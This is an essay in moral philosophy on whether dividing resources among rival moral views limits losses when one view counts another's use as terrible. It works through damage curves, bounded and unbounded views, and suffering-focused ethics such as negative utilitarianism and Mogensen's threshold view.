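# When one moral view counts another's share of resources as a catastrophe

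## Dividing resources among moral views

Diversification among moral views means dividing money, land or other resources among several sets of values instead of using everything as one of them recommends. A moral view here is a set of values that ranks outcomes or forbids acts. A person or group may hold one, and a person who is unsure may give it some credence, or probability of being correct. A view's resource share is the part of all resources that its holders may use as they see fit. The usual argument for dividing resources is that any single view might be mistaken, and staking everything on a mistaken view may lose nearly everything that matters.

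### The charity case

Much of the philosophical work on dividing resources among moral views concerns moral uncertainty, in which someone has thought about ethics and still does not know which view is right. In *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, Harry Lloyd imagines an investment banker, J, who plans to give away most of what she earns. She has 60% credence in a view on which global health charities are by far the best recipients, and 40% credence in a view on which the best are charities that fight climate change for the sake of future generations. The best charities on each view are second best on the other. The two views agree on everything else, including where J should work and what she should eat.

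A natural response is that J should give 60% of the money to global health and 40% to the climate charities. Lloyd calls this response Proportionality. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, state it as a general rule that someone with x% credence in a moral theory should use x% of her resources as the theory recommends. They suspect that many people share the intuition and point out that philanthropists already act on something like it, citing Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, who promised to give away billions of dollars.

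The established rules for moral uncertainty give a different answer. Under one, J follows the theory in which she has most credence, so she gives all the money to global health. Under the most popular one, she works out how strong her moral reasons for each option are on each view, weights the results by her credences, and chooses the option with the highest average. Lloyd supposes that on each view a dollar does five times as much good at the favoured charity as at the other. If J gives h% to global health, the outcome scores 100 + 4h on the health view and 500 − 4h on the climate view. The weighted average is 260 + 0.8h, which is highest when h is 100, so she again gives all the money to global health.

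| J's gift | Score on the health view | Score on the climate view | Credence-weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| All to global health | 500 | 100 | 340 |
| 60% to health, 40% to climate | 340 | 260 | 308 |
| All to climate | 100 | 500 | 260 |

By dividing the resources, J accepts an average result 32 points lower to raise her worst result from 100 to 260.

Whether that is a sensible trade is disputed. In ordinary investment, a proportional split often looks like a bias. Lloyd cites the finding that savers offered four bond funds and one stock fund often put four-fifths of their money into bonds, while savers offered one bond fund and four stock funds often put four-fifths into stocks. He replies that moral uncertainty differs from uncertainty about facts. A gambler who bets on a die thousands of times can rely on the average, because good and bad rolls offset each other. But if the health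 view is mistaken about J's gift this year, it is mistaken about the same gift every year, so the errors never offset each other. Lloyd also doubts that the average means anything, since it assumes that a point on one view is worth a point on the other. Proportionality does not require such an exchange rate, and Lloyd thinks none exists.

The rule applies only to what one can divide, and Kaczmarek and colleagues concede that it gives no guidance to someone who must either push a man in front of a runaway trolley or leave him alone. Lloyd's full theory, which treats each moral view as an owner who can trade and sign contracts, is partly an attempt to fill this gap.

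### One conscience or several powers

J is one person dividing her own money. Other writers also speak of shares when several groups, each with real power, divide a country, the world or outer space. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, gives an example. Suppose most people hold fairly ordinary values and a smaller group are total utilitarians, who want the greatest possible sum of wellbeing. The majority could make the Milky Way into its idea of a good society while the utilitarians settled all the other galaxies within reach, and each side would get a future close to the best it could imagine.

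Writers move freely between the two settings. Kaczmarek and colleagues, for instance, support their advice to an uncertain donor with Toby Ord's work on moral trade, in which distinct people make an exchange that each thinks improves the world by their own moral standards. The analogy is useful, but the settings differ in ways that matter for everything that follows.

J sets the size of each view's share by her credence in it, so a good argument can change it overnight. When groups divide resources, the shares depend on power, and a group keeps its territory even if its neighbours think little of its values. J divides because she fears that she is wrong, whereas a group that is sure of itself accepts a share because it cannot have the whole. Only an observer who does not know which group is right has J's reason for wanting power spread out. Forethought reasons this way when it warns that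 a small ruling circle is less likely to include anyone with the correct view.

J also has more control over her donations than a group has over its neighbours. She can cancel any donation, and she is responsible for any harm her money does. A group can seldom cancel what its neighbours do, and may not feel responsible for it. Lloyd quotes Hilary Greaves and Owen Cotton-Barratt, who model an uncertain person's views as bargainers, as admitting that the bargaining is "only metaphorical" and that no obvious fact settles what would happen if the talks failed. If talks between real groups failed, something definite would happen, possibly a war.

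### The assumption behind the idea

In both settings, division reassures people because they assume that another view's share is at worst wasted. In J's case it is better than wasted, since each view scores a dollar to the rival charity at one point, a fifth of the score for the best use. As long as no use of resources scores below zero, a view's own share guarantees it a minimum. If a view is linear, meaning that twice the resources used its way are twice as good, then 40% of the resources secures at least 40% of the value that all of them could have produced, whatever happens to the rest.

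Kaczmarek and colleagues describe a donor torn between soup kitchens and deworming pills. They remark that splitting the money appeals partly because soup kitchens neither thwart nor promote deworming. They then describe a donor torn between total utilitarianism and anti-natalism, the view that it is wrong to bring people into existence. She gives half her money to a fertility programme and half to contraception. One programme adds as many births as the other prevents, so the donations cancel out. According to both views, buying bed nets against malaria would have been better.

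That donor ends at zero, but factory farming can leave a moral view below zero. Forethought puts the number of land animals that factory farms slaughtered at over 70 billion by 2025. In a hypothetical country, an animal advocate runs a sanctuary on her land and her neighbours run chicken sheds on theirs. She considers the sheds worse than empty land. More land for the sanctuary would help the animals she takes in, but it would do nothing for the chickens next door unless it came from her neighbours.

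The same objection can arise between J's own views. Suppose that her 40% credence lay in a view that gives great weight to the suffering of farmed animals, with the other 60% still in global health. Plant (2022), in *The Meat Eater Problem*, asks what follows for saving human lives if meat eating is wrong because of what the animals go through. He takes other researchers' estimate of the chickens alive in the United States in a year, about 1,440 million chicken life-years, and compares it with the human population, which gives roughly five years of chicken life for each year of human life. If chickens on factory farms have bad lives, then a person who lives another year and eats as Americans do must be more than five times as happy as a chicken is unhappy, or the extra year does more harm than good. This comparison leaves out the grief of the person's family, the other animals people eat,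 and the fact that some people eat no meat.

Plant says that whether saving lives is the greater evil depends on how human happiness compares with animal misery. He expects reasonable people to disagree about that comparison and some to accept the conclusion, but he does not claim to have proved it. The ratio also comes from American diets, so it would overstate the harm wherever people eat less meat. But even some credence in the conclusion is enough to undermine J's arrangement. If the conclusion is true, the 60% of her money that goes to global health does harm, and the 40% that goes to animals has to offset that harm before it does any net good.

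### Moral externalities

The advocate's loss resembles what economists call an externality, a cost that falls on people who had no part in the decision that caused it. The standard example is smoke, but some economists extend the idea further. The welfare economist E. J. Mishan, in a textbook quoted in Econlib's *Externalities Handle with Great Care*, allowed that an externality can arise "from an awareness of what is happening to others".

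A moral externality is a loss that one moral view attributes to the way another uses its share of resources, even though that use has no physical effect outside the share. A chicken farm can cause both physical and moral externalities, because its greenhouse gases affect everyone's climate and some moral views count its chickens' suffering as a loss. *Monetizing the externalities of animal agriculture* (Kuruc 2023) tries to price both. It finds the climate part conceptually simple because economists already have a method for pricing a tonne of carbon, but pricing animal suffering requires the modeller to take an ethical position.

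Filters, fences and distance deal with physical spillover but do nothing about a moral externality. Mishan's phrase does not quite fit the advocate, because although awareness makes her unhappy, she objects to how the chickens are treated. A pill that made her forget the sheds would make her feel better without helping the chickens. She has reason to refuse it, because in her view things would be just as bad if she had never heard of factory farming.

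The advocate's objection to her neighbour's chicken shed isn't envy either. An envious person minds that someone else has more, and giving him the same will usually satisfy him. Giving the advocate an equally large shed would double what she objects to. Forethought mentions people who might want more galaxy-sized works of art than a rival has. They also lose when the rival builds, but only because they care about their ranking. Egalitarians are harder to classify, since some think that making well-off people better off can be bad because it increases inequality. A fair test is whether the objector would still object if he were the one with more. If so, his loss is a moral externality.

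Moral externalities also arise in legal disputes, such as the US Supreme Court case *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the in-state sale of certain pork from breeding pigs kept in stalls too small for them to lie down, stand up or turn around in. Two groups of pork producers from outside California sued, arguing that the ban interfered with how they did business. A Californian who supports the ban for the pigs' sake objects to something that happens on a farm in another state and does not physically affect her.

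### Worthless uses and terrible ones

Most people find most of what others do with their money a little pointless, and dividing resources among moral views works well despite this. Problems arise when holders of one view consider another view's use of its share worse than leaving that share unused. One test is how much they would give up to have the other share lie idle. If they think a neighbour's golf course is merely worthless, they might pay to get the land, but they would pay nothing to have it fenced off and abandoned. If they think the golf course is terrible, they would pay a great deal to have it fenced off, even if they got none of the land.

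For farmed animals, the zero point is non-existence. Kuruc cites Espinosa and Treich's result that, leaving climate aside, shrinking the industry makes the world better if and only if the animals do not have lives worth living. Two people who give chickens the same moral weight can therefore disagree about whether shrinking the industry is good because they disagree about what life in a shed is like.

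Another of Lloyd's examples illustrates the difference with numbers. A person with 100 units to spend is split between two moral views. On each view, a unit spent on its own favourite good is worth 10, and a unit spent on the rival's favourite is worth −10. If she splits the money evenly, the gain of 500 on each view is cancelled by a loss of 500. If each view instead rated the other's favourite good at 0, the total on each would be 500. In Lloyd's example, the two views can avoid this loss by agreeing to buy a third good that both rate at 9, but such a good does not always exist.

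If the split is instead 60 to 40, the view with the smaller share ends at −200, which it considers worse than if somebody had destroyed all the money at the start. A view might also count each unit of the rival's spending as −100, for example because it thinks torture is far worse than pleasure is good. That view could control 90 of the 100 units and still finish below zero, with 900 gained and 1,000 lost. Forethought observes that many views give bads more weight than goods. The loss also need not grow in a straight line as the condemned use spreads, and the shape of its growth, called the damage curve, matters a good deal.

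If the worst anyone can do with a share is waste it, a view's holders can work out their worst result from the size of their own share. If a share can be used for something terrible, their worst result depends on what other people do with theirs. J can refuse to fund what one of her views abhors, though her other view loses out. A group cannot block what its neighbour does with the neighbour's own territory. What can still limit the loss in either case?

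## When division limits losses and when it makes them certain

Division limits the loss when a little of a condemned use is much less bad than a lot of it. Let D(s) be the damage, according to a moral view, when a share s of all resources goes to a use that view condemns. With no resources going to that use there is no damage, so D(0) = 0. For convenience, let D(1), the damage when all resources go to it, be 100.

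Under division, a share s of the resources certainly goes to the condemned use, and the damage is D(s). Under winner-take-all, the condemned use gets everything with probability s and nothing otherwise, so the expected damage is s × D(1), since D(0) is zero. Division is therefore better in expectation only if D(s) < s × D(1). If s is a tenth, for example, a tenth of the resources must do less than a tenth of the damage that all of them would do.

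Groups face this lottery whenever they fight for control and each wins with a probability that matches its strength. Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, imagines a contest between deep ecologists, who want to keep wild ecosystems as they are, and animal welfarists, who would remove many of them to reduce the suffering of wild animals. Each side values victory at 100 and defeat at 0, and their chances are even, so fighting has an expected value of 50 for each. In the compromise, the welfarists remove 60% of the suffering wild animals, starting with those the ecologists care about least, such as insects that larger animals do not depend on. The ecologists might also value this outcome at 60, so both sides get 60 for certain. The ecologists' damage curve starts almost flat because they would miss the first animals removed the least.

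Other damage curves give very different results:

| Damage curve | Division, s = 0.1 | Lottery, 10% chance of 100 | Division, s = 0.01 | Lottery, 1% chance of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared: 100 × s² | 1 | 10 | 0.01 | 1 |
| Linear: 100 × s | 10 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Square root: 100 × √s | about 32 | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Any at all is a catastrophe | 100 | 10 | 100 | 1 |

With the squared curve, division removes nine-tenths of the expected damage, and with the linear curve it leaves it unchanged. With the square-root curve, division roughly triples the expected damage at a 10% share and multiplies it by ten at a 1% share, so shrinking the condemned share reduces the damage less than one would hope. If even the smallest amount is a catastrophe, division replaces a one-in-ten risk of the worst outcome with certainty.

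Environmental economists face a version of this problem. Helfand and Rubin (1994), in *Spreading versus Concentrating Damages*, consider policy in the presence of "nonconvexities", which here means damage curves that do not keep getting steeper. For example, one more lorry on a noisy road bothers residents less than the first lorry on a quiet road, so sending all the traffic down one road may do less harm than sharing it out.

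The condition applies to one share at a time, so the same view can favour division at one share and the lottery at another. Suppose a view's holders barely mind a condemned use while it stays below a fifth of all resources, but mind it greatly beyond that. If the damage is 100 when the use takes everything, they might put it at 2 for a tenth of resources and 90 for three-tenths. At a tenth, division does damage of 2, while the lottery's expected damage is 10. At three-tenths, the figures are 90 for division and 30 for the lottery.

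### What the numbers measure

A curve like this needs a scale, and one way to set it is with gambles. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* gives extinction a value of 0 and the best future that humanity could realistically achieve a value of 1. A view values a future at 0.5 if it considers that future exactly as good as a coin toss between the best future and extinction. Damage can be measured the same way. Someone who puts the damage from a tenth at 32 is indifferent between the other view certainly getting a tenth of the resources and a 32% chance of it getting them all.

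On this scale, the numbers already include the holders' attitude to risk, so expected damage is the right thing to compare. The condition then means only that people should divide if they prefer a certain tenth to a one-in-ten chance of the whole, and the real disagreement is about why a view's curve has its shape. If D instead counted something physical, such as the number of animals in pain, equal expected damage would not settle which option to choose. Someone who most wants to avoid the worst case would choose a certain damage of 10 over a one-in-ten chance of 100.

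The damage curve also leaves out what a view's holders gain from their own share. If their gains are linear, the omission makes no difference, because they value a share of 1 − s the same as a 1 − s chance of getting everything. If their gains level off quickly, as the ecologists' do, they have a further reason to divide. Tomasik also describes an agent for whom the value of a happy brain grows with the square of its size. A guaranteed half of all matter M is worth M²/4 to this agent, and an even chance of all of it is worth M²/2, so the agent prefers to gamble. He thinks such agents are rare.

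### Many holders

So far there have been two parties. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* examines how the result changes as more people hold power. In its basic model, a fraction p of people want to use distant galaxies in the way that is actually best, a fraction q want to use them in some incompatible way, and everyone else is content with what is nearby. On a linear view, the expected value is p/(p + q) of the maximum once there are enough holders to include at least one person who wants the distant galaxies. Adding more holders brings the actual result closer to that figure but does not raise the expected value.

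The essay then adds a few "destroyers", any one of whom can reduce the value of everything to zero. Its author guesses that between one person in ten thousand and one in a hundred million is a destroyer, and calls the guess wild. With these figures, adding holders helps until there are about ten thousand, then does harm. The essay gives this danger less weight than the benefits of diversity, because a single person probably could not destroy so much.

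That reassurance does not extend to a view on which any amount of the condemned use is a catastrophe, because one small share used that way is enough, even if it affects no one else's share. Suppose one person in ten thousand would use a share in the condemned way. If one person chosen at random controls everything, the chance of a catastrophe is 0.01%. If ten thousand people chosen at random each get a share, the chance that at least one of them causes a catastrophe is about 63%.

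### When both views condemn each other

Suppose two views condemn each other's use of resources. Each counts a unit of its own use as +1 and a unit of the other's as −k. If they split the resources equally, each gains 1/2 from its own half and loses k/2 from the other's, for a total of (1 − k)/2. When k is 0, each view counts the other's half as merely wasted and gets 0.5. When k is 1, as in Lloyd's example of two favourite goods, both end at zero. When k is 3, both end at −1, which is worse for each than if nobody had used anything.

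A lottery does not help the two views, because equal chances of +1 and −k also average (1 − k)/2. An unequal split cannot help them both either. A view with share a gets a − k(1 − a), which is above zero only if a is greater than k/(1 + k). If k is 3, each view needs more than three-quarters of the resources, and they cannot both have that.

If the views condemn each other to different degrees, k₁ and k₂, both sides can have their minimum shares only if k₁/(1 + k₁) + k₂/(1 + k₂) is less than 1, which simplifies to k₁ × k₂ < 1. Division can therefore work despite strong condemnation on one side if the other side hardly minds. Suppose the holders of one view count each unit their neighbours use as −5, and the neighbours count each unit used by the first group as −0.1. The strict side needs more than 83% and the mild side more than 9%. A split of 88 to 12 leaves both above zero, but the mild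 side must accept a small share.

When k is above 1, the two sides face a prisoner's dilemma. Both would gain from a pact to leave everything unused, but each gains 1/2 by its own standards from using its half, whatever the other side does.

### One view that condemns and one that does not

Often only one side condemns the other. Call the two views T and S. On view T, it is good to fill space with a vast population. On view S, what matters is the suffering that such a population would contain. A safeguarded population is one whose makers give up a tenth of what T values in order to remove nine-tenths of what S objects to. Each view scores one unit of resources as follows:

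| Use of one unit | Value on T | Value on S |
|---|---|---|
| Vast population without safeguards | 1 | −1 |
| Vast population with safeguards | 0.9 | −0.1 |
| Empty space | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the holders of each view get half of the resources to use freely. T's holders fill their half with a population without safeguards, which scores highest on T. S's holders leave their half empty, since no use of it scores above zero on S. The total score is then 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5 on T and 0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × 0 = −0.5 on S.

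S's share is worth something to its holders only because it keeps T's population out. Even with nine-tenths of the resources, S's holders would end at −0.1. T's holders think S's empty half is a waste, but they keep the full value of their own. A lottery would be no better for S than equal division, because its damage curve is linear and an even chance of −1 is also worth −0.5. If S had a square-root curve instead, equal division would leave it at about −0.71. If T's holders added safeguards to their half, T would get 0.45 and S would get −0.05, so the two sides might have something to bargain over.

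The scores are invented, but people do hold positions like these. Tomasik's essay considers how people who want to reduce suffering should deal with other factions. He has significant reservations about human settlement of space, but he would let others pursue it because they care about it so much. He hopes that in return they would consider safeguards against suffering.

### Views with a ceiling

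T is both linear and unbounded, meaning there is no limit to how good things can get. On a bounded view, value cannot rise above some ceiling, no matter how many resources people use or how well they use them. The ceiling on S is zero, because nothing scores better on it than empty space, but other bounded views can have ceilings well above zero. Forethought uses this distinction in its essay to ask how much of the best possible future could be lost through small mistakes, according to a given view.

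On an unbounded linear view, a future can easily lack most of the value it could have had, because achieving that value requires almost all resources to go to very specific uses. Forethought estimates that about 20 billion galaxies are within reach. An ideal society that never left the Milky Way would achieve one part in 20 billion of the best future's value, assuming that the other galaxies went to no very good use. But putting a small share of resources to uses the view condemns reduces the total value only slightly. If 1% of resources go to something exactly as bad as the best use is good, and the rest go to the best use, the result is still 98% of the maximum.

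A ceiling does not always change this. The most natural bounded view caps the value of the whole universe. If the universe is vast and full of other civilisations, humanity can move that value only a tiny way along the curve. A short stretch of a smooth curve is nearly straight, so in practice this view is linear too.

A ceiling on value matters in practice only if it applies to the difference humanity makes and is low enough for humanity to come near it. Forethought thinks such views have serious problems. They can rank one option above another that has at least as good a chance of reaching every level of total value and a better chance of reaching some. But they fit the common intuition that a happy, peaceful civilisation in our own solar system would already be nearly as good as things need to be.

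### Counting goods and bads together or separately

For a moral view with a low ceiling on value, the effect of the uses it condemns depends on whether it applies the ceiling before or after combining goods and bads. Forethought's *Better Futures*, the series that includes the essay, describes two methods. Let g be the quantity of good things, b the quantity of bad things, and v a function that rises quickly at first and flattens as it nears the ceiling. A view that counts jointly subtracts the bads from the goods and then applies the function, giving v(g − b). A view that counts separately applies the function to each and then adds the results, giving v(g) + v(−b).

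Forethought compares a future with 10 units of good and 1 of bad to a future with 5 units of good and no bad. Take, for example, the value function v(x) = x/(1 + |x|), which approaches 1 as goods increase and −1 as bads increase. The purely good future scores v(5), about 0.83, whether goods and bads are counted jointly or separately. If they are counted jointly, the mixed future scores v(9), or 0.90, which is better. If they are counted separately, it scores v(10) + v(−1), about 0.91 − 0.50 = 0.41, which is much worse.

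Counting goods and bads separately makes a view extremely sensitive to small amounts of bad. Suppose that one good solar system is enough to get more than halfway to the ceiling, and that bads count symmetrically. If a civilisation spreads over all 10²² stars within reach and one part in 10²² is bad, the bad part adds up to one solar system, which takes it more than halfway to the floor. The total is then below half of the maximum, even if the goods are almost at the ceiling. The same proportion of the world's wealth, which Forethought puts at $400 trillion, is about four millionths of a cent.

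The two methods also disagree about whether to divide resources. Suppose resources are so plentiful that a small fraction is enough to reach the ceiling of 1 or the floor of −1, and that the condemned use is as bad as the view's own use is good. For comparison, the linear view also runs from −1 to 1. A view's chance of winning the lottery equals its share.

| View | Holds 90%: division | Holds 90%: lottery | Holds 10%: division | Holds 10%: lottery |
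|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.8 | 0.8 | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| Bounded, counted separately | about 0 | 0.8 | about 0 | −0.8 |
| Bounded, counted jointly | about 1 | 0.8 | about −1 | −0.8 |

With separate counting, a small condemned share does nearly as much damage as a large one, almost as if any amount were a catastrophe. But a small share of the view's own also secures nearly all the good it could want. These effects cancel, so division leaves the view at about zero whatever its share. Holders with 90% of the power would therefore rather gamble, while holders with 10% are much better off dividing. With joint counting, division gives the larger side nearly everything it could want by its own standards, so the larger side would rather divide and the smaller side would rather gamble.

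The joint method's weakness is at the point of balance, where a view with slightly more than half the resources is near its ceiling and one with slightly less is near its floor. Forethought calls this scale-tipping. If a million galaxies of bad things were exactly offset by galaxies of good things, adding one happy civilisation around a single star would turn a future no better than extinction into a nearly ideal one. Forethought finds this strange, which is one reason it finds separate counting more natural.

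In a discussion of *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, a summary of the essay, one commenter objected that counting goods and bads separately requires a unit, and that it is hard to choose between moments, whole lives and galaxies. If the unit is a moment, every toothache counts as a bad. If it is a whole life, a happy life counts as a good despite its toothaches, so a future could contain no bads even though everyone in it sometimes suffered. The commenter proposed multiplying average welfare by a function of population size that levels off. A co-author of the essay agreed that this avoids scale-tipping, but replied that it would probably make near-term extinction look very good.

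### No limit on the bad

In these examples the bads have a floor, but Forethought doubts that any view should have one. Near the floor, further suffering would hardly count, so under a view that counts goods and bads separately, it could be right to add any amount of it to gain a little happiness. Without a floor, bads keep adding up after goods have reached their ceiling.

Parfit (2016), in *Can We Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion?*, considers views on which each extra good life adds less value than the one before and the total they can add is limited. He thinks these views face strong objections. Beard and Kaczmarek, in *On Theory X and What Matters Most*, describe how, if there is no limit on the value that bad lives subtract, a population in which nearly everyone lives very well and a tiny minority live terribly may be very good while it is small. As it grows in the same proportions, it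 becomes worse and can end up very bad. For example, suppose good lives can add at most 100 in total, the good lives on one planet already add almost that much, and each terrible life subtracts 1. One planet with a single terrible life scores about 99. A thousand such planets score about −900, although none of them is worse than the first.

Beard and Kaczmarek think this absurd, and Parfit responded by denying that the value of good lives has any limit. If someone keeps the limit on goods but sets none on bads, a larger share of the universe hardly adds to what their own side can achieve, while every additional unit of resources used in ways they condemn counts in full. Forethought points out that if the limit on goods is low enough, the view approaches strict negative utilitarianism, on which only suffering counts. S is at that extreme, so its holders can do nothing with their own half to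 offset what T's holders do with the other.

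## Suffering-focused views and vast populations

The invented view S, on which nothing scores better than empty space, is an extreme member of a family of real moral views. *Suffering-Focused Ethics* (Vinding 2020) uses its title as an umbrella term for all ethical views that give special priority to reducing suffering. People who hold such views need not think that happiness is worthless or that most lives are miserable. Vinding describes himself as happy and exuberant. He used to be a classical utilitarian, someone who gives happiness and suffering equal weight and wants to maximize happiness minus suffering.

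Vinding's disagreement with his former self is sharpest when populations are enormous. He asks whether extremely happy lives for 99.999999% of 10³² people could justify lives full of extreme suffering for the rest. The rest would number 10²⁴, and their agony would be far more than the Earth could ever hold, even though most people would call a future that fails only one person in a hundred million wonderful. Vinding adds that requiring a very high ratio of happiness to suffering does not prevent this, since a large enough happy population can meet the ratio while a vast number of people suffer.

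### Versions of the view and their damage curves

Strict negative utilitarianism holds that one population is better than another if and only if it contains less suffering. Philosophers usually trace the idea to Karl Popper. In a passage quoted in *Compassionate Principlism*, an article on medical ethics, he wrote that there is "no symmetry between suffering and happiness", and that suffering makes a direct appeal for help, while nothing similar calls on us to make a contented man happier. The view has a few academic sympathisers. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Point-by-point critique of Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian* mentions J. W. N. Watkins, who called himself "sort of negative utilitarian", and Gustaf Arrhenius and Krister Bykvist, who place themselves in the same family of views. If twice as many sufferers are twice as bad, the damage curve is a straight line, and dividing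 the resources leads to the same expected damage as allocating them by lottery.

Other people count happiness but give suffering much more weight. Suppose it takes w good lives to offset one life of extreme suffering, and a fraction r of all lives contain such suffering. The population is then good on balance as long as r is below 1/(1 + w). If w is 100, the cut-off is about one life in a hundred. The damage curve is again a straight line, but below the cut-off it slopes the other way, so each extra share of resources used to create such a population is a gain. Two people who agree on w can still disagree about whether a neighbour's vast population is a catastrophe if they expect different amounts of suffering in it. Some writers call a view "downside-focused" if, given the facts, its holders should work mainly on preventing bad outcomes instead of securing good ones. Even a classical utilitarian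 would be downside-focused if she expected the future to be miserable.

One can also hold that no amount of good outweighs the worst suffering. In *The weight of suffering*, Mogensen (2022) calls a precise version of this position lexical threshold negative utilitarianism. On this view, some kind of tortured life is so bad that adding even one to the world makes things worse, however many good lives come with it.

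This view need not imply the damage curve on which any amount of a condemned use is a catastrophe. Even if the first tortured life outweighs all happiness, a second still makes things worse, and a trillion are far worse than two. When amounts of torture are compared only with each other, the damage can grow in proportion to the number of tortured lives. The choice between division and a lottery then depends on how the view handles risk, which Mogensen leaves open. Someone who wants the lowest expected number of tortured lives is indifferent between the two, while someone who above all wants no such life ever to exist prefers the lottery.

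The claim that adding happy people has no value has much the same result. The philosopher Jan Narveson summed it up in a slogan: "We are in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people." Philosophers call this claim, combined with the belief that adding miserable people is bad, the Asymmetry. *Critique of MacAskill's "Is It Good to Make Happy People?"*, a reply to the philosopher William MacAskill, gives one defence of it, that suffering is a problem wherever it exists, while missing pleasure is no problem if nobody exists to be deprived of it. Narveson's slogan allows great concern for the happiness of people who already exist. But everyone in a vast new population is an extra person, so their happiness adds nothing and their suffering counts in full. The damage curve for distant galaxies is therefore the same as under strict negative utilitarianism.

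In another version, the total value of goods levels off as they increase, but the total badness of bads does not. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes* cites Thomas Hurka as sympathetic to both claims, and Parfit's remark that "the badness of extra suffering never declines". On this version, the damage curve gets steeper as the settled region grows, so division does better than a lottery. But if a few planets are enough to bring the goods near their limit, nearly all of the steepening happens at the start. The curve is then practically straight across billions of galaxies, and division has little advantage over a lottery.

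### One life in a million

If a future contains 10²⁰ lives, and all are very good except for one in a million that contains extreme suffering throughout, then 10¹⁴ lives are full of extreme suffering. That is about twelve thousand times the number of people alive today. The table scores this future on three views, beside a future a tenth of the size and one in which only one life in a billion contains extreme suffering. On the total view, each good life adds 1 and each bad life subtracts 1. On the exchange-rate view, a good life also adds 1, but a bad life subtracts ten million. On strict negative utilitarianism, each bad life subtracts 1 and good lives add nothing. An empty universe scores zero in every row, and scores in different rows are not comparable.

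| Moral view | One in a million suffers | A tenth of the size, same rate | Full size, one in a billion suffers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total view | about 10²⁰ | about 10¹⁹ | about 10²⁰ |
| Exchange rate of ten million to one | about −9 × 10²⁰ | about −9 × 10¹⁹ | about 9.9 × 10¹⁹ |
| Strict negative utilitarianism | −10¹⁴ | −10¹³ | −10¹¹ |

On the total view, the suffering reduces the future's potential value by two parts in a million. Even at an exchange rate of a thousand to one, the future keeps 99.9% of that value. It stops being good overall only when the rate reaches about a million to one. At ten million to one the future is a disaster, but making extreme suffering a thousand times rarer would make it close to the best possible. On the strict view, only abolishing extreme suffering would do that. Mogensen's threshold view gives the same result here, since nothing can compensate for the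 kind of life every sufferer has.

He also describes a weaker version, on which good lives may compensate for a few tortured lives but not for some larger number of them. He suggests ten billion as a reasonable limit because philosophers often use that number in the thought experiment he starts from. If one life in a million is tortured, a population of 10¹⁶ would contain ten billion tortured lives. Someone who held a ten-thousandth of the resources in the example could therefore pass the limit alone.

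The choice of unit matters here too. Mogensen's threshold applies to whole lives, so if each sufferer spent a week in agony and then lived well for a century, none of their lives need fall below it. Under strict negative utilitarianism, every hour of the agony would still count.

### What a larger share is worth

Like S's holders, a strict negative utilitarian gains from a larger share only because it keeps resources from others. On his view, filling his share with beings who never suffer is no better than leaving it empty. If his side held 99% of the resources in the example and left them unused, the remaining 1% would still contain 10¹² lives of extreme suffering, over a hundred times the present human population. If it held 99.9%, the number would fall to 10¹¹. The other side could reach the same number while keeping all the resources, by making suffering a thousand times rarer.

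Leaving resources idle to prevent suffering also prevents many good lives. Each 1% that moves to his side prevents 10¹² terrible lives and about 10¹⁸ good ones. He might use it to relieve suffering elsewhere if there were any, but as far as anyone knows, the rest of the observable universe has none. People with a moderate exchange rate are in a better position because they also want good lives, and they can use their own share to create them more carefully than others would.

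### Could an advanced society abolish suffering?

People who can settle other galaxies can probably also cure diseases and redesign minds. Many of them will want suffering gone, and few will want more of it, so the one-in-a-million rate may be far too high. For someone with a finite exchange rate, this reply could be decisive. On the stricter views, the rate of tortured lives must be under one in 10²⁰ to keep their expected number in the example below one. Mogensen cites an estimate that the expected number of future people is 10²⁸. With that many people, the rate would have to be under one in 10¹⁸ to stay below even his weaker limit of ten billion.

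Suffering can also persist because it is useful to someone. Tomasik imagines a company that trains robots with a very effective learning method that makes them suffer. Campaigners want a ban, but after a long fight the legislature still allows the method where the company shows an ethics committee a clear need. This is a large improvement, but some robots still suffer. War could also cause suffering. Vinding cites Daniel Deudney and Phil Torres, who argue that colonies spread through space would live in permanent fear of one another and often fight. If they are right, the one-in-a-million rate is too optimistic.

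Defenders of a threshold view can reply to part of this by lowering the threshold. Mogensen points out that if it is set at a severe enough level of suffering, nobody can be sure that any life will ever fall below it. That weakens the case against a vast population, but some lives that most people would call unbearable would then no longer fall below the threshold.

In 2021, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger called for a global ban until 2050 on all research that directly aims to create artificial consciousness or knowingly risks doing so. He thought the scientific and philosophical understanding of consciousness and suffering was far too weak to justify the risk. Because people can copy artificial systems, one mistake could lead to what he called an "explosion of negative phenomenology", a sudden and enormous increase in bad experience. He wanted researchers to refine the ban as they learned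 more, and allowed that they might lift it early or extend it.

Metzinger's case does not depend on strict negative utilitarianism. On a total view, too, a thirty-year delay loses little in a future that might last billions of years, while creating minds that suffer and spread could do great harm. A total utilitarian would worry that a temporary ban might become permanent, or that careful researchers would obey it while careless ones did not. A welfare floor sets a minimum quality of life for created minds, whereas Metzinger's ban stops people from creating such minds at all. Under either rule, a group that complied only within its own share would do nothing for minds in anyone else's.

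### Do good lives make up for bad ones?

A total utilitarian will say that 10²⁰ splendid lives more than make up for 10¹⁴ terrible ones, just as the good days in a good life make up for the bad ones. The usual reply is that the same person has both the good and the bad days, while a tortured person gains nothing from a stranger's joy.

Ursula Le Guin's story "The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas" describes a blissful city whose happiness depends on the misery of one child locked in a cellar. Many readers sympathise with the citizens who leave, and some philosophers take this as evidence that nothing can outweigh such suffering. Mogensen thinks readers are instead objecting to the use of the child as a means to other people's happiness, and he notes that walking away does not help her. He then imagines that the child lives in a distant country and suffers for reasons unrelated to the city, but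 that the citizens could rescue her only by destroying their own happiness. In this case he no longer feels that leaving her there is unjustified. The philosopher Jamie Mayerfeld, who considers a similar case, still does. Moral views that hold separate territories are in this second situation, since the suffering on one side of the border does not produce the happiness on the other.

Mogensen also argues for the threshold view without relying on such stories. The argument starts from two premises. One is that some number of lives of unrelieved agony, say ten billion, is worse than any number of lives that are only just not worth living. The other is that for any number of good lives, some number of these barely bad lives would outweigh them.

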